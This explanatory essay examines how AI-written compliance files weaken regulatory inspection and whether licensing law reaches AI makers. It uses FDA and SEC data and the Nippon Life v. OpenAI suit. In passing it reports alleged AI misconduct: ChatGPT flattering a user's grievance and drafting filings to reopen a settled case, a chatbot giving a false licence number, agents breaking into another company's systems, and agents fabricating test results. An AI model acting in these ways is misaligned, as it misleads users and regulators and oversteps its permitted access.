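Brokers can see every order a customer's AI agent places, but most regulators see a firm's work only when they visit the firm or ask for its records. AI agents make this kind of oversight harder because good paperwork becomes weaker evidence that the people who submitted it know their field. If agents also bring in more firms, the same number of inspectors has to cover them all.

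### When every file looks clean

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, 100 of them unqualified. Each firm keeps a file of procedures and records, and an inspector calls the file clean if it has no gaps or obvious mistakes. Before AI, 95 percent of qualified firms and 20 percent of unqualified ones can produce a clean file. The table shows what happens if AI raises the rate for unqualified firms to 95 percent, and then if it also triples the number of unqualified firms to 300.

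| Situation | Clean files from qualified firms | Clean files from unqualified firms | Unqualified share of clean files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| AI writes the files | 855 | 95 | 10% |
| AI also triples unqualified entry | 855 | 285 | 25% |

Before AI, 10 percent of all firms are unqualified, but only 2.3 percent of firms with clean files are. Once AI writes the files, the share among firms with clean files is also 10 percent, so reading a file no longer helps an inspector judge whether a firm is qualified. If unqualified entry also triples, a quarter of the firms with clean files are unqualified.

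Faulty files also become less useful for identifying unqualified firms. Before AI, 45 qualified and 80 unqualified firms have faulty files, so an inspector who visited only those 125 firms would find 80 of the 100 unqualified ones. With AI, only five of the 50 firms with faulty files are unqualified. This may be the bigger loss, because inspectors use bad paperwork to decide which firms to examine more closely.

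These numbers are invented, and 95 percent is probably too high for today's newcomers. Purolea's paperwork, for example, lacked process validation. If AI raised the unqualified firms' success rate only to 60 percent, they would account for 6.6 percent of clean files. A complete file also contains test results, so an honest newcomer who never ran the tests will have a gap there however well the agent writes. But agents will probably leave out fewer requirements as they improve, and a dishonest newcomer can have an agent invent the results.

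### More firms for the same inspectors

Suppose inspectors visit 400 different firms a year, chosen at random. If the number of firms grows from 1,000 to 1,200, each firm's chance of a visit in a given year falls from 40 percent to 33 percent.

If inspectors visit 400 firms a year, the chance of a visit is 40 percent when there are 1,000 firms and 33 percent when there are 1,200. If breaking a rule saves a firm 100 a year but costs it 280 when an inspector finds out, the average penalty with 1,000 firms is 0.4 × 280 = 112, and the firm does better to obey. With 1,200 firms the average penalty falls to about 93, and the firm does better to break the rule. Breaking the rule becomes profitable once the chance of a visit drops below 100/280, or about 36 percent, which happens when the number of firms grows by 12 percent, to 1,120.

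The calculation assumes that every visit uncovers the violation, that nobody else would report it, and that owners know the odds and care only about the average result. A regulator could restore the balance with 29 extra visits or by raising the penalty to just over 300. A higher penalty looks cheaper, but a small company can't pay more than it has, and its owner may close it instead of paying.

Penalties also deter only people who know they are breaking a rule. If Purolea really had never heard of process validation, no fine for skipping it would have made a difference. The risk from a firm like that depends on how long it sells products before someone explains the rule. With random visits, the average wait is about two and a half years if inspectors visit 40 percent of firms each year, and three years if they visit 33 percent.

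### How many firms inspectors reach

The starting figure of 40 percent is realistic for drug factories before the pandemic. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 1,671 FDA inspections in fiscal 2019, when about 4,200 factories were subject to inspection. The next table compares this with later years and with the share of investment advisers the SEC examines.

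| Regulator and fiscal year | Share checked in the year |
|---|---|
| FDA, 2019 | 40% |
| FDA, 2023 | 22% |
| FDA, 2025 | 21% |
| SEC, 2019 to 2024 | 14% to 16% |
| SEC, 2025 | 13% |
| SEC, 2026 (estimate) | 9% |
| SEC, 2027 (estimate) | 11% |

The FDA figures divide inspections by factories, so they slightly overstate coverage if some factories had more than one visit. The 2025 figure comes from the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, which lists 1,248 inspections and 5,953 sites. Unlike GAO, the FDA left out inspections before a drug's approval and included 1,704 sites that make medical gases such as oxygen. Without the gas sites, the 2025 figure would be at most 29 percent, still well below the 2019 level.

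Newcomers using AI can't explain this decline, most of which happened by 2023. The number of sites in the FDA's catalogue fell by 1 percent between 2021 and 2025. An earlier count that excluded the gas makers rose 11 percent in the five years to 2024, according to The Medicine Maker, largely because of firms that sell only products without approved applications, such as homeopathic remedies. Purolea was such a firm, but most of that growth came before agents could write a factory's procedures.

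The main problem has been keeping inspectors. Between November 2021 and June 2024, the vacancy rate in the FDA's main pool of about 230 drug investigators rose from 9 to 16 percent. The agency hired 105 people into this pool from the start of fiscal 2022 and lost 105. According to GAO, investigators can spend up to 75 percent of their time travelling, and a new food or drug inspector may need two to three years of training. In March 2026 the FDA described its efforts to hire investigators and reduce the burden on them, but GAO still lists its recommendation on attrition as open. The agency as a whole had more than 1,000 open jobs in November (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

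Inspectors also have a backlog. The FDA postponed most routine inspections in 2020, which increased the number of factories it had never inspected or hadn't inspected in five years. GAO found that these overdue sites were still affecting which sites the FDA chose to inspect in 2024. New sites also keep being added. The catalogue gained 1,187 sites between 2021 and 2025 and lost 1,233, so the total stayed about the same even though many of the sites changed.

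Under the simple model's assumptions, the FDA's 2023 rate means a penalty has to exceed about 450 to deter a violation worth 100. The FDA commonly threatens to hold up a firm's pending approvals, but it can't do this to firms like Purolea that have never applied for one. It can still seize their products or ask a court to stop production.

The SEC examines an even smaller share of firms. At a rate of 9 percent of advisers a year, an adviser chosen at random would wait about 11 years on average for an examination. The SEC's examination staff fell from 1,135 in 2024 to a planned 942 in 2026. The figures for 2019 to 2024 come from the SEC's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), and the later ones come from *The SEC's shrinking budget* (2026), a summary of the following year's budget document by Warrant, a compliance-software company.

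*The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) reports that SEC officials say they can still do their job but concede that the effects of lost skills might not show immediately. The agency lost 17.8 percent of its staff in fiscal 2025, more than five times the previous year's rate. But most financial newcomers are too small to register with the SEC, so their chance of being examined depends on the state. Tipsters who count as publishers are not routinely examined.

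### Fields without routine inspections

The inspection model fits law poorly because state bars don't send inspectors to look for unauthorised practice. They rely mainly on complaints, which works if clients can tell that something went wrong. A client whose AI-drafted will is invalid may never find out, and the heirs may discover the problem years later, after the person who sold it has drafted thousands more. More newcomers would also leave bar staff less time to investigate each complaint.

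Building departments normally review every set of plans that needs a permit, so extra applications lengthen the queue or shorten the reviews. Suppose a city's reviewers have 150 hours a week for 50 applications, or three hours each. If cheap AI drawings raise the number to 60 a week, the city can cut each review to two and a half hours or let the backlog grow by ten applications a week. A shorter review might miss that the plans leave out the snow load. Judges face much the same choice with the extra lawsuits from people without lawyers.

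A department under pressure to issue permits quickly will probably shorten its reviews, because applicants complain about delays and nobody notices a missed load until the roof sags. Cities could track how many errors their reviewers catch by slipping a few plans with known errors into the queue each year.

### What Purolea's inspection proves

The Purolea case suggests that inspection can still work, since investigators caught the firm in three days despite its AI-written documents. They found insects and leaves, which no AI agent could have removed, and the owner's answer about validation showed how little the firm knew. Inspectors can evidently learn a lot by walking around and talking to people, even when the documents are useless.

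But the FDA inspected Purolea after the firm had sold its products, and sent its warning letter five months later, when unexpired products were still on the market. The delay mattered more to customers than to the firm. Investigators had explained the missing validation to the firm in person, and production had already stopped by the time of the letter. Customers probably had no way of knowing about the problems until the FDA published them.

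Inspection sometimes comes only after people have been harmed. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating drug-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops, which blinded some people and killed others. Its inspectors then found that the manufacturer had failed to follow procedures for preventing contamination, which helped explain the infections.

One success also doesn't show how many similar firms the FDA has missed. In fiscal 2025, 18 percent of drug inspections found faults serious enough to justify regulatory action, as did nearly 22 percent of those in the United States. The agency picks riskier sites to inspect, so the rate at uninspected sites is probably lower. But even at 10 percent, about 470 of the roughly 4,700 uninspected sites would have faults that serious.

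Other warning systems are weak for the products a newcomer is most likely to make. Companies with approved applications must tell the FDA about significant quality problems, usually within three working days, but that rule doesn't cover products sold without an approved application. Patients and health workers can report any drug, and they sent 12,276 reports about quality in fiscal 2025. Only 2.5 percent concerned products without an application, although the FDA's catalogue lists more than 140,000 such products. Some are low-risk and rarely cause trouble, but other problems may go unreported because patients mistake a defective product, such as a shingles cream that doesn't work, for a stubborn illness.

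### Checking before the first sale

An inspection before opening would have caught Purolea's problems before anyone bought its products. The FDA already makes such inspections for some drugs that need approval. It can skip the visit if the factory recently passed one for a similar or more complex product, which makes sense for an established company but wouldn't apply to a newcomer. But the agency made only 156 inspections in support of applications in fiscal 2025, 53 of them in the United States, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. A firm that sells under a drug monograph, or wrongly assumes that its homeopathic remedy is exempt from approval, can start without any visit.

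About 300 new sites a year joined the catalogue between 2021 and 2025, so visiting each before its first sale would add roughly a quarter to the FDA's current number of inspections. The actual increase would be smaller, because some new sites already get a visit before approval and others will get an early routine one. Such visits seem feasible for makers of swallowed or injected drugs, but hard to justify for every supplier of bottled oxygen.

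According to Citeline's *Warning Letters Mount As FDA Completes Initial Inspections Of Under-The-Radar Facilities*, when the FDA set out some years ago to visit every factory it had never inspected, it found that these sites were more likely to have serious manufacturing faults. Those firms were already selling drugs. Some of the difference may reflect the kind of company that had escaped notice for years, rather than newness, but either explanation favours an early visit.

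The main danger is that an honest founder who has paid for premises and equipment could run out of money while waiting for an inspector. Staff cuts make this worse. In Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026), the securities lawyer Jessica Magee warns that new investment advisers may have to wait longer for review before they can begin regular work. A deadline for reviews would help, as long as firms can't start automatically when the regulator misses it. Otherwise, an understaffed regulator would let in every applicant it hadn't reviewed in time.

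A founder can also prepare carefully for the first inspection and relax afterwards. An inspector who visits early can confirm that the firm knows about validation and has done it, but not that workers will still clean the tanks properly two years later.

### Testing the product

AI can improve the description of a tablet without changing what is in it, so laboratory tests remain useful even when paperwork no longer is. The FDA has tested aerosol non-prescription drugs for benzene, which can cause cancer, and other non-prescription drugs for the poisons diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. In fiscal 2025, the agency collected more than 25,000 samples across everything it regulates (FDA, 2026).

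Testing a small sample usually misses a fault that affects one tablet in a thousand. It is much more likely to catch a poison that came in with an ingredient and spread through the whole batch, because almost any bottle will contain it. Inspectors could buy one bottle of each new liquid medicine from a shop, without the manufacturer's cooperation, and test it for the few contaminants most likely to kill someone. But the tests would detect only those contaminants, and a clean result wouldn't show that later batches will also be clean.

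A construction inspector can measure whether the builder installed the beam shown on the drawing, but not whether the designer accounted for the weight of snow. Financial regulators can ask the bank or broker that holds clients' money how much is in the account. This is a good way to catch an adviser who invents profits, but it doesn't identify one who reports results truthfully and picks stocks badly.

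### Asking people to explain their work

Inspectors could also interview whoever signed the documents to see whether that person can defend them as the compliance consultant Asa Waldstein recommends. They might ask, for example, what the firm would do if a batch failed its test.

Suppose that 90 percent of qualified firms and 30 percent of unqualified ones pass such an interview. If inspectors interviewed all 1,140 firms with clean files in the worst case above, about 770 qualified and 86 unqualified firms would pass. The unqualified share would fall from 25 percent of the firms interviewed to 10 percent of those that passed. About 85 qualified firms would fail, perhaps because a competent chemist was nervous or spoke poor English. A bad interview should therefore lead to a closer inspection, not to closure.

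Purolea is the only real evidence here, and it is encouraging but slight. The FDA could gather more by having investigators score a short, standard interview before they look at the factory, then checking whether low scores predict serious faults. This would add perhaps an hour to each inspection.

Interviews work best if the firm can't rehearse. For years the FDA generally gave foreign factories advance notice, and in 2022 it began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India and China. By May 2024 it had started 110 of them, along with 32 announced ones for comparison. But the pilot counts inspections with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced, while firms in the announced group get at least eight weeks. Three days is plenty of time for an agent to coach an owner on the firm's procedures, so regulators that want revealing interviews should probably give no notice.

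The FDA sends two investigators on these visits for safety, instead of the usual one, so they cost more. A good interview also requires an investigator who can recognize wrong answers, and GAO found that attrition has left the agency with many inexperienced investigators. A new investigator could work from a list of questions but would find it harder to spot a fluent answer that makes no sense.

### Choosing whom to visit

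Regulators target their inspections, whereas the simple model assumed they choose firms at random. The FDA ranks factories by the danger of what they make, their record and recalls, and how long they have gone without a visit. Good targeting can help more than extra staff. Suppose again that there are 1,200 firms, 300 of them unqualified, and 400 visits. Random visits reach about 100 of the unqualified firms. If all 300 are among the 500 newest firms, visiting only new firms reaches 240. Inspectors would be wise to save some visits for the other 700 firms, which would otherwise know that nobody was coming. If 100 visits went to those older firms, the remaining 300 would still reach 180 of the unqualified.

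Inspectors have little record by which to judge newcomers. The FDA used firms' reports of how much of each drug they had made to help choose inspections for fiscal 2026, but registrants had filed them for only 52 percent of non-prescription monograph products, compared with at least 80 percent of approved ones. A missing report may itself be useful, because a firm that doesn't know it has to file one may not know about process validation either. In October 2025 the agency had 9,571 registrants on its reminder list, which is too many to visit, but the agency could combine that list with others, such as a list of firms that have never had an inspection.

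The SEC gives priority to financial advisers it has never examined, especially new ones, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, predicts in *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (2026) that staff cuts will push the agency towards larger advisers. Both could be right if the SEC examines new advisers first and then spends most of its remaining time on large ones. This makes some sense because large firms hold more of the public's money, but a small adviser who passed one early examination would then go a long time without another.

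Targets for the number of visits can lead inspectors to choose the wrong firms. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency's planning for examinations of brokers focused too much on numerical targets, which may have drawn attention away from risk. An examiner who needs ten more visits by September will prefer easy ones. The fall in the share of advisers examined, from 15 to 9 percent, could therefore matter less than it appears if the SEC drops the least useful examinations first.

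*Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) describes an FDA pilot of one-day inspections. Former officials object that a traditional inspection can take a week or more to document serious problems. One of them, Michael Rogers, spent nearly 35 years in inspection jobs and thinks that with its present resources the agency "just can't achieve what is required". If a short visit takes half the staff time of a full one, inspectors have to find more than half as many violations for it to be worthwhile. They might do so at a factory with insects on the floor, but at a tidy one with polished documents they may spend the whole day reading.

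### Making newcomers pay for inspection

Charging firms fees can let a regulator hire more inspectors as more firms enter. Suppose an inspection costs $30,000 and the regulator wants to inspect 40 percent of firms each year. It charges every firm $12,000 a year. If 200 more firms enter, their fees bring in $2.4 million, which pays for 80 more inspections and keeps the rate at 40 percent.

Industry fees already provide nearly half of the FDA's funding, according to GAO's *FDA* (2026). Outsourcing facilities, a type of large-scale drug compounder, pay fees that help fund their own inspections, according to FDA's *FY 2025 CQA Annual Report*. But although FDA funding grew from 2008 to 2024, mostly through fees, the agency made far fewer drug inspections in 2023 than in 2019. It can't use more money to add experienced investigators quickly if training takes two to three years and people leave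 as fast as they arrive. Fees would help more if some of the money went toward raising investigators' pay or reducing their travel.

A fee may also keep firms out. The FDA reports that some sites gave up their registration because of the fees on makers of non-prescription monograph drugs. If those firms were like Purolea, the public benefited when they left. But a fee screens for money rather than knowledge, so it would stop a careful pharmacist with a small workshop before it stopped an ignorant founder with rich investors. Charging more for reinspection after a failed inspection would be fairer, since the firms that cause the extra work would pay for it.

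### Regulators' own AI

Regulators also have AI. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff, and announced that its uses would include identifying high-priority inspection targets. The agency doesn't seem to have published evidence that Elsa is better than the existing ranking at identifying the worst factories. It could test this by inspecting 100 sites chosen by each method and 100 chosen at random, then comparing how often investigators find serious faults. The investigators shouldn't know how a site was chosen, because they may search harder if they expect trouble.

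The SEC has set up an AI task force, and its chief AI officer is surveying how the agency's divisions use AI. The inspector general warns that budgets and AI expertise are uncertain. The SEC has also mishandled simpler automation. Its technology office introduced an automated policy it poorly understood, which wiped former chair Gary Gensler's official phone and destroyed federal records. The office's mistake resembles that of a founder who runs a factory on procedures nobody there understands.

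The most obvious way for a regulator to use AI is to check every firm's files. A human inspector doesn't have time to read the files of 1,200 firms every year, but a model could compare them all against the full list of requirements in a day or two. If the FDA had asked Purolea to upload its validation report before the first sale, even a mediocre model would have detected that there wasn't one, and the firm would have learned about the requirement from a rejected form instead of an investigator.

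This would most help honest newcomers who want to comply and don't know how. It would do little about dishonest firms, which could run a similar model first, find the same gaps in their files, and have an agent fill them with results from tests that nobody did. After a few months, nearly every file would pass. Firms would be better informed, which is useful, but the regulator would be no better at telling which of them were competent.

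For the same reason, the move towards remote examinations may be badly timed. Morgan Lewis expects staff shortages to make the SEC do more of its examinations off-site and with data. The FDA expanded remote reviews of factories' records during the pandemic, and some led to import alerts and follow-up inspections, but agents could not yet write a convincing set of records in an afternoon. The FDA has since cut back on remote reviews and plans to keep them mainly for targeted use.

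Remote checks are much safer when the data doesn't come from the firm. An adviser's agent can write the compliance manual but can't alter the trades recorded at the client's broker. AI is well suited to searching millions of those trades for odd patterns. Drug regulators could copy this by requiring independent laboratories to send test results for new products straight to them, with a copy to the manufacturer.

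## Whether licensing law reaches AI systems and their makers

Inspections and penalties are effective only if someone is responsible for the work. When ChatGPT drafts a lawsuit, a state could try to hold the user, the software or the developer responsible, but there is a plausible defence for each.

### User, software or developer

Users can usually say they were acting for themselves. The Illinois State Bar Association's *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* describes an earlier case about company registration forms. A layperson could lawfully fill in and file the forms, but anyone who advised that person on them would be taking part in unauthorised practice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, argues that a friend who gave the kind of legal help at issue in that lawsuit would clearly have broken the law.

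A state can't punish software. In a discussion published by Thomson Reuters, one participant argues that AI can't commit unauthorised practice because it isn't a person. Another replies that a corporation made the AI, and corporations are legal persons. The reply is right, but it doesn't settle whether the corporation gave advice or only sold a tool.

Courts have already considered whether licensing law reaches products that help people do their own legal work. *When technology & regulation clash*, by Markovich and Friedman, traces that history from self-help books to LegalZoom and generative AI. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because the author wasn't advising anyone in particular. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned a will-writing program, and the state legislature quickly exempted software clearly labeled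 as no substitute for a lawyer. In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri let a lawsuit against LegalZoom proceed because the company turned customers' answers into finished documents instead of selling them blank forms.

The more a product tailors its help to one customer, the more it resembles legal practice. US law similarly distinguishes investment newsletters from personal financial advice. ChatGPT tailors its help much more than LegalZoom did in 2011, since it can read a user's letters and write arguments about that user's case.

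### A settled case comes back

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA and claimed disability benefits from its insurer, Nippon Life, for injuries to her hands and elbows. The insurer stopped paying in 2021 and she sued. They settled in January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she gave up all claims under the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which normally means for good.

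A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly said he was. She fired her lawyers and on 22 January 2025, fifteen days after the lawyer's reply, filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case.

Federal rules allow only a year to file a motion on the grounds she used, and that year was due to end two days later. Someone without legal training could easily have missed the deadline if they had to write the motion alone.

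However, one of the motion's two grounds was a rule about misconduct by the opposing party, when she was accusing her own former lawyer of pressuring her to sign a blank signature page. A lawyer would probably have noticed this mistake, which someone who had never read the rule would miss. The judge denied the motion three weeks later, ruling that second thoughts were no reason to reopen the case.

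According to the complaint, Dela Torre filed 21 other motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena in the old case. In March 2025 she added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, where she then filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof (one document is counted in both totals). Nippon Life says all this cost it about $300,000.

The insurer argues that she couldn't have filed so much without ChatGPT, because she had no legal experience and said her hands and elbows were injured. That is a convincing explanation for the number of filings, but ChatGPT didn't give her the idea of challenging the settlement. Four days before she allegedly began using it for legal help, she had told her lawyer that she wanted to do so. The most important difference between the lawyer and ChatGPT in this case may be that only the lawyer refused to help her.

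These are one side's allegations. Forrest notes in a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss that it isn't clear how much ChatGPT recommended and how much Dela Torre did on her own (Forrest and Caravello, *Containment and Counsel*).

### Three claims against OpenAI

In March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. It accuses OpenAI of tortious interference (wrongly inducing someone to break a contract), abuse of process (using court procedures for an improper purpose) and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

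The insurer also wants the court to bar OpenAI permanently from practising law in Illinois. A ban could matter far more than the money, because the insurer counts legal research, analysis, advice and drafting as practising law in its complaint. An order that broad would take ChatGPT's legal help away from everyone in the state, including tenants facing eviction who have no other help.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT isn't a person and "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". It said Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judge in her cases to decide whether her arguments were any good. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims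 require.

Kalish thinks OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too", because it also praises ChatGPT for improving access to justice. This criticism is partly unfair, since a calculator can help people with their taxes without any knowledge of tax law. But it is odd to deny that ChatGPT has any legal skill when it can draft a motion under a particular federal rule and, according to the complaint, scored 297 on the bar exam.

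In reply, Nippon Life shifted its focus from ChatGPT to OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed intent through how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. Nippon Life also cited OpenAI's account of its AI agents breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon Life says contradicts the claim that ChatGPT merely predicts words.

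The Hugging Face argument doesn't help much, because an agent can pursue a goal single-mindedly without OpenAI intending that a customer break a settlement. The monitoring argument is also too broad, because if automated monitoring counted as knowledge, OpenAI would know the terms of every contract that any user has pasted into ChatGPT.

Even a chatbot's knowledge and encouragement might not be enough to prove tortious interference. Nippon Life has to show that OpenAI intentionally induced a breach, and Dela Torre already wanted to reopen the case. That is less of a problem for its abuse of process claim, where Nippon Life argues that anyone who knowingly helped is liable. But it still has to show that somebody at OpenAI, or perhaps ChatGPT itself, knew the filings were improper.

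In July the motion to dismiss was on hold while the court considered a request to reassign the case, according to Forrest and Caravello. The case was still pending on 9 October.

### The statute Nippon Life didn't use

Illinois has two laws against the unauthorised practice of law. Nippon Life sued under the Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and provides that "no person" may practise law without a licence. It didn't use the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which Kalish calls the obvious fit.

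OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a person has some support in the older law, where wording such as "himself or herself" suggests that legislators had human beings in mind. But Illinois's general rules for reading statutes allow "person" to include a corporation, so the court could ask whether OpenAI practised law, regardless of whether ChatGPT is a person. The question wouldn't arise under the 1917 law, which applies to corporations.

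Money is a likely reason for the insurer's choice. The Attorney Act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, lets courts award actual damages, a civil penalty of up to $5,000 and other relief. A violation of the Illinois General Assembly's *Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act* (2005) is a petty offence with a maximum fine of $500. The 1917 law also exempts non-profit corporations, which might have removed the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two defendants, from the case.

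The Attorney Act is also difficult to apply because it describes complaints filed in the state's circuit courts, and Nippon Life sued in federal court. The insurer may have anticipated this objection, since its complaint also relies on federal courts' power to control who practises before them.

A more basic problem is that licensing laws mainly protect clients. Kalish describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court said the licence requirement protected a litigant against the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The litigant here, Dela Torre, has no complaint about ChatGPT. She called it a tool "specifically designed to help individuals like [her]", and the company suing is her opponent.

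Nippon Life can at least point to a financial loss. In 2023 another federal court in Illinois dismissed a law firm's suit against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", because the firm hadn't shown that DoNotPay had harmed it.

If the court rules that ChatGPT falls outside the Attorney Act because it isn't a person, prosecutors could still try charging OpenAI under the 1917 law. A $500 fine would be trivial for the company, but a conviction might matter. If the court rules for Nippon Life, anyone whose opponent used a chatbot might have a reason to sue the chatbot's developer, and developers would probably make their chatbots refuse legal questions in Illinois.

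### Treating ChatGPT as a defective product

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product liability. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. On this theory, nobody needs to decide whether AI can practise law, and a company can't escape liability for a dangerous design by adding a disclaimer.

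The article proposes three design requirements: firm refusals to draw legal conclusions about a user's own situation, records of how the system produced any legal output, and a clear statement of what information it lacks about the court and the case. The first would have stopped ChatGPT from drafting Dela Torre's motion, but it would also stop ChatGPT from drafting an answer for a tenant with a good defence against eviction.

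Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a lawsuit, and 100 of them have hopeless cases that would each cost the other side $10,000. Refusing all 1,000 prevents $1 million of harm, but if the help is worth $2,000 to each of the other 900, it also costs them $1.8 million. A chatbot that first asked whether the user had signed a settlement, and talked half of the hopeless plaintiffs out of filing, would prevent $500,000 of harm at almost no cost. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a reasonable alternative design would ask better questions rather than refuse to help.

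The article says that ChatGPT drafted the motion without information that the court had dismissed the case, but the complaint alleges that Dela Torre told ChatGPT her lawsuit was closed and described the settlement. The complaint's version makes the design look worse, because in it ChatGPT had the important facts and still didn't dissuade her from filing.

Nippon Life mentions product liability in its reply but hasn't made a product-liability claim. Such a claim might fail because the insurer's loss is mostly legal fees, and Illinois generally doesn't allow recovery of purely financial losses under product-liability law, which mainly covers injuries and property damage.

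The theory fits physical harm much better. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

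Product liability law could also help someone injured by a beam that an AI system designed. But if the homeowner forgot to tell the system about snow, the developer would blame the homeowner, and a jury would have to decide whether a reasonably designed system would have included a question about it.

### Chatbots that claim to have a licence

In 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that gave a false medical licence number. The case is simpler than Nippon Life's because the licence number was false, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot's advice was good or where general information ends and medical practice begins. Character.AI tells users that its characters are fictional, but a user who reads a specific licence number may reasonably think the number is real.

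The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a similar approach against DoNotPay. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer and hadn't employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers, and may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The FTC didn't have to show that DoNotPay had practised law, and the company could keep selling its software.

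Consumer-protection law can also apply to companies that do not claim to hold a licence. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

These cases don't cover a chatbot that truthfully describes itself as AI and gives confident but incomplete advice, because it doesn't deceive anyone about its credentials. Purolea's agent, for instance, presumably never claimed to be a quality manager.

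### What the new state laws forbid

By November 2026 seven states had restricted or banned AI therapy. Illinois's 2025 law lets only licensed professionals provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but the AI may not make treatment decisions on its own or talk with clients as a therapist. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation.

California's narrower AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products and their advertising from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. The state's licensing boards can enforce it against companies that develop or deploy the AI.

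According to the law firm Dechert, the first version of New York's bill S7263 would have barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws reserve for professionals, and would have let individuals sue. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, compared such a chatbot to a person who poses as a doctor and makes someone ill.

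That comparison supports a ban on impersonation, but the first version went much further. Even a chatbot that disclosed it was AI might have violated that version by explaining a lease. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* notes that the word "substantive" would be especially unclear for chatbots built into patient portals, where a licensed professional is still involved in the patient's care.

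Legislators narrowed the bill in May 2026. The new version would bar companies from knowingly letting their chatbots impersonate licensed professionals and would require a clear notice that users are talking to AI, according to Forrest and Caravello. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) page showed the bill in the Rules Committee in July. In October, New York's governor signed a separate law about companion chatbots and children.

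These laws treat AI products and people who use AI quite differently:

| Law | AI product that serves the public | Unlicensed person who uses AI in their own business |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | May not provide therapy | May not sell therapy, with or without AI |
| California's AB 489 | May not imply that a licensed health professional gives the advice | Covered if they offer customers such a product |
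| New York's S7263A (not yet law) | May not impersonate a licensed professional | Probably covered if they put such a chatbot on their website |

Of the three laws, only the Illinois one would clearly stop an unqualified founder from personally delivering advice written by AI, and the state's older licensing laws already restricted much of that. None of them would affect someone who has an agent draft the procedures for a drug factory. AB 489 might not cover even MEDVi's invented doctors, because the company was using AI-made pictures to advertise drugs, not offering medical advice from an AI.

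This isn't necessarily a mistake, because manufacturing rules already cover the drug factory's founder. But none of these laws adds a check before the first sale.

The therapy bans may have the opposite problem of keeping out products that would help. Someone who can't afford a therapist might do better with a carefully tested chatbot than with nothing. A product can also avoid some of these bans by calling itself a wellness or self-help app, so the bans may discourage honest labeling more than they stop the service. States could test this by tracking what people use instead when a therapy app leaves.

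### Is legal advice free speech?

Developers can argue that licensing laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The most relevant case doesn't involve AI. It concerns Upsolve, a non-profit that wanted to train non-lawyers, including a pastor in the Bronx, to give free advice on a one-page form for answering debt-collection lawsuits. New York treats such advice from non-lawyers as unauthorised practice of law.

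In 2022, a federal judge in *Upsolve v. James* stopped New York from enforcing the rule against the programme. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025. It agreed that the rule restricted speech, but found that the rule didn't single out any particular message. New York therefore had to pass only an intermediate test, which requires the rule to serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The appeals court sent the case back for the judge to apply that test.

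Upsolve could win under the intermediate test. Its trained volunteers would give only narrow advice, and most of the people they advise would otherwise have no help. ChatGPT answers questions about every area of law without such limits, so a state could more easily argue that it needs a broad rule. But that rule would also suppress a much larger amount of useful speech.

Other courts have reached different results. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with a Texas vet who had emailed advice about animals he hadn't examined. Another court let North Carolina require a surveying licence for drone maps. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with a Colorado counsellor who challenged a ban on conversion therapy for minors, because the ban, as applied to talk therapy, favoured one viewpoint. An ordinary licensing law doesn't favour a viewpoint, so *Chiles* probably helps AI developers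 less than it first appears. The Texas vet was fully trained, so his win is weak evidence of how courts would treat people who aren't.

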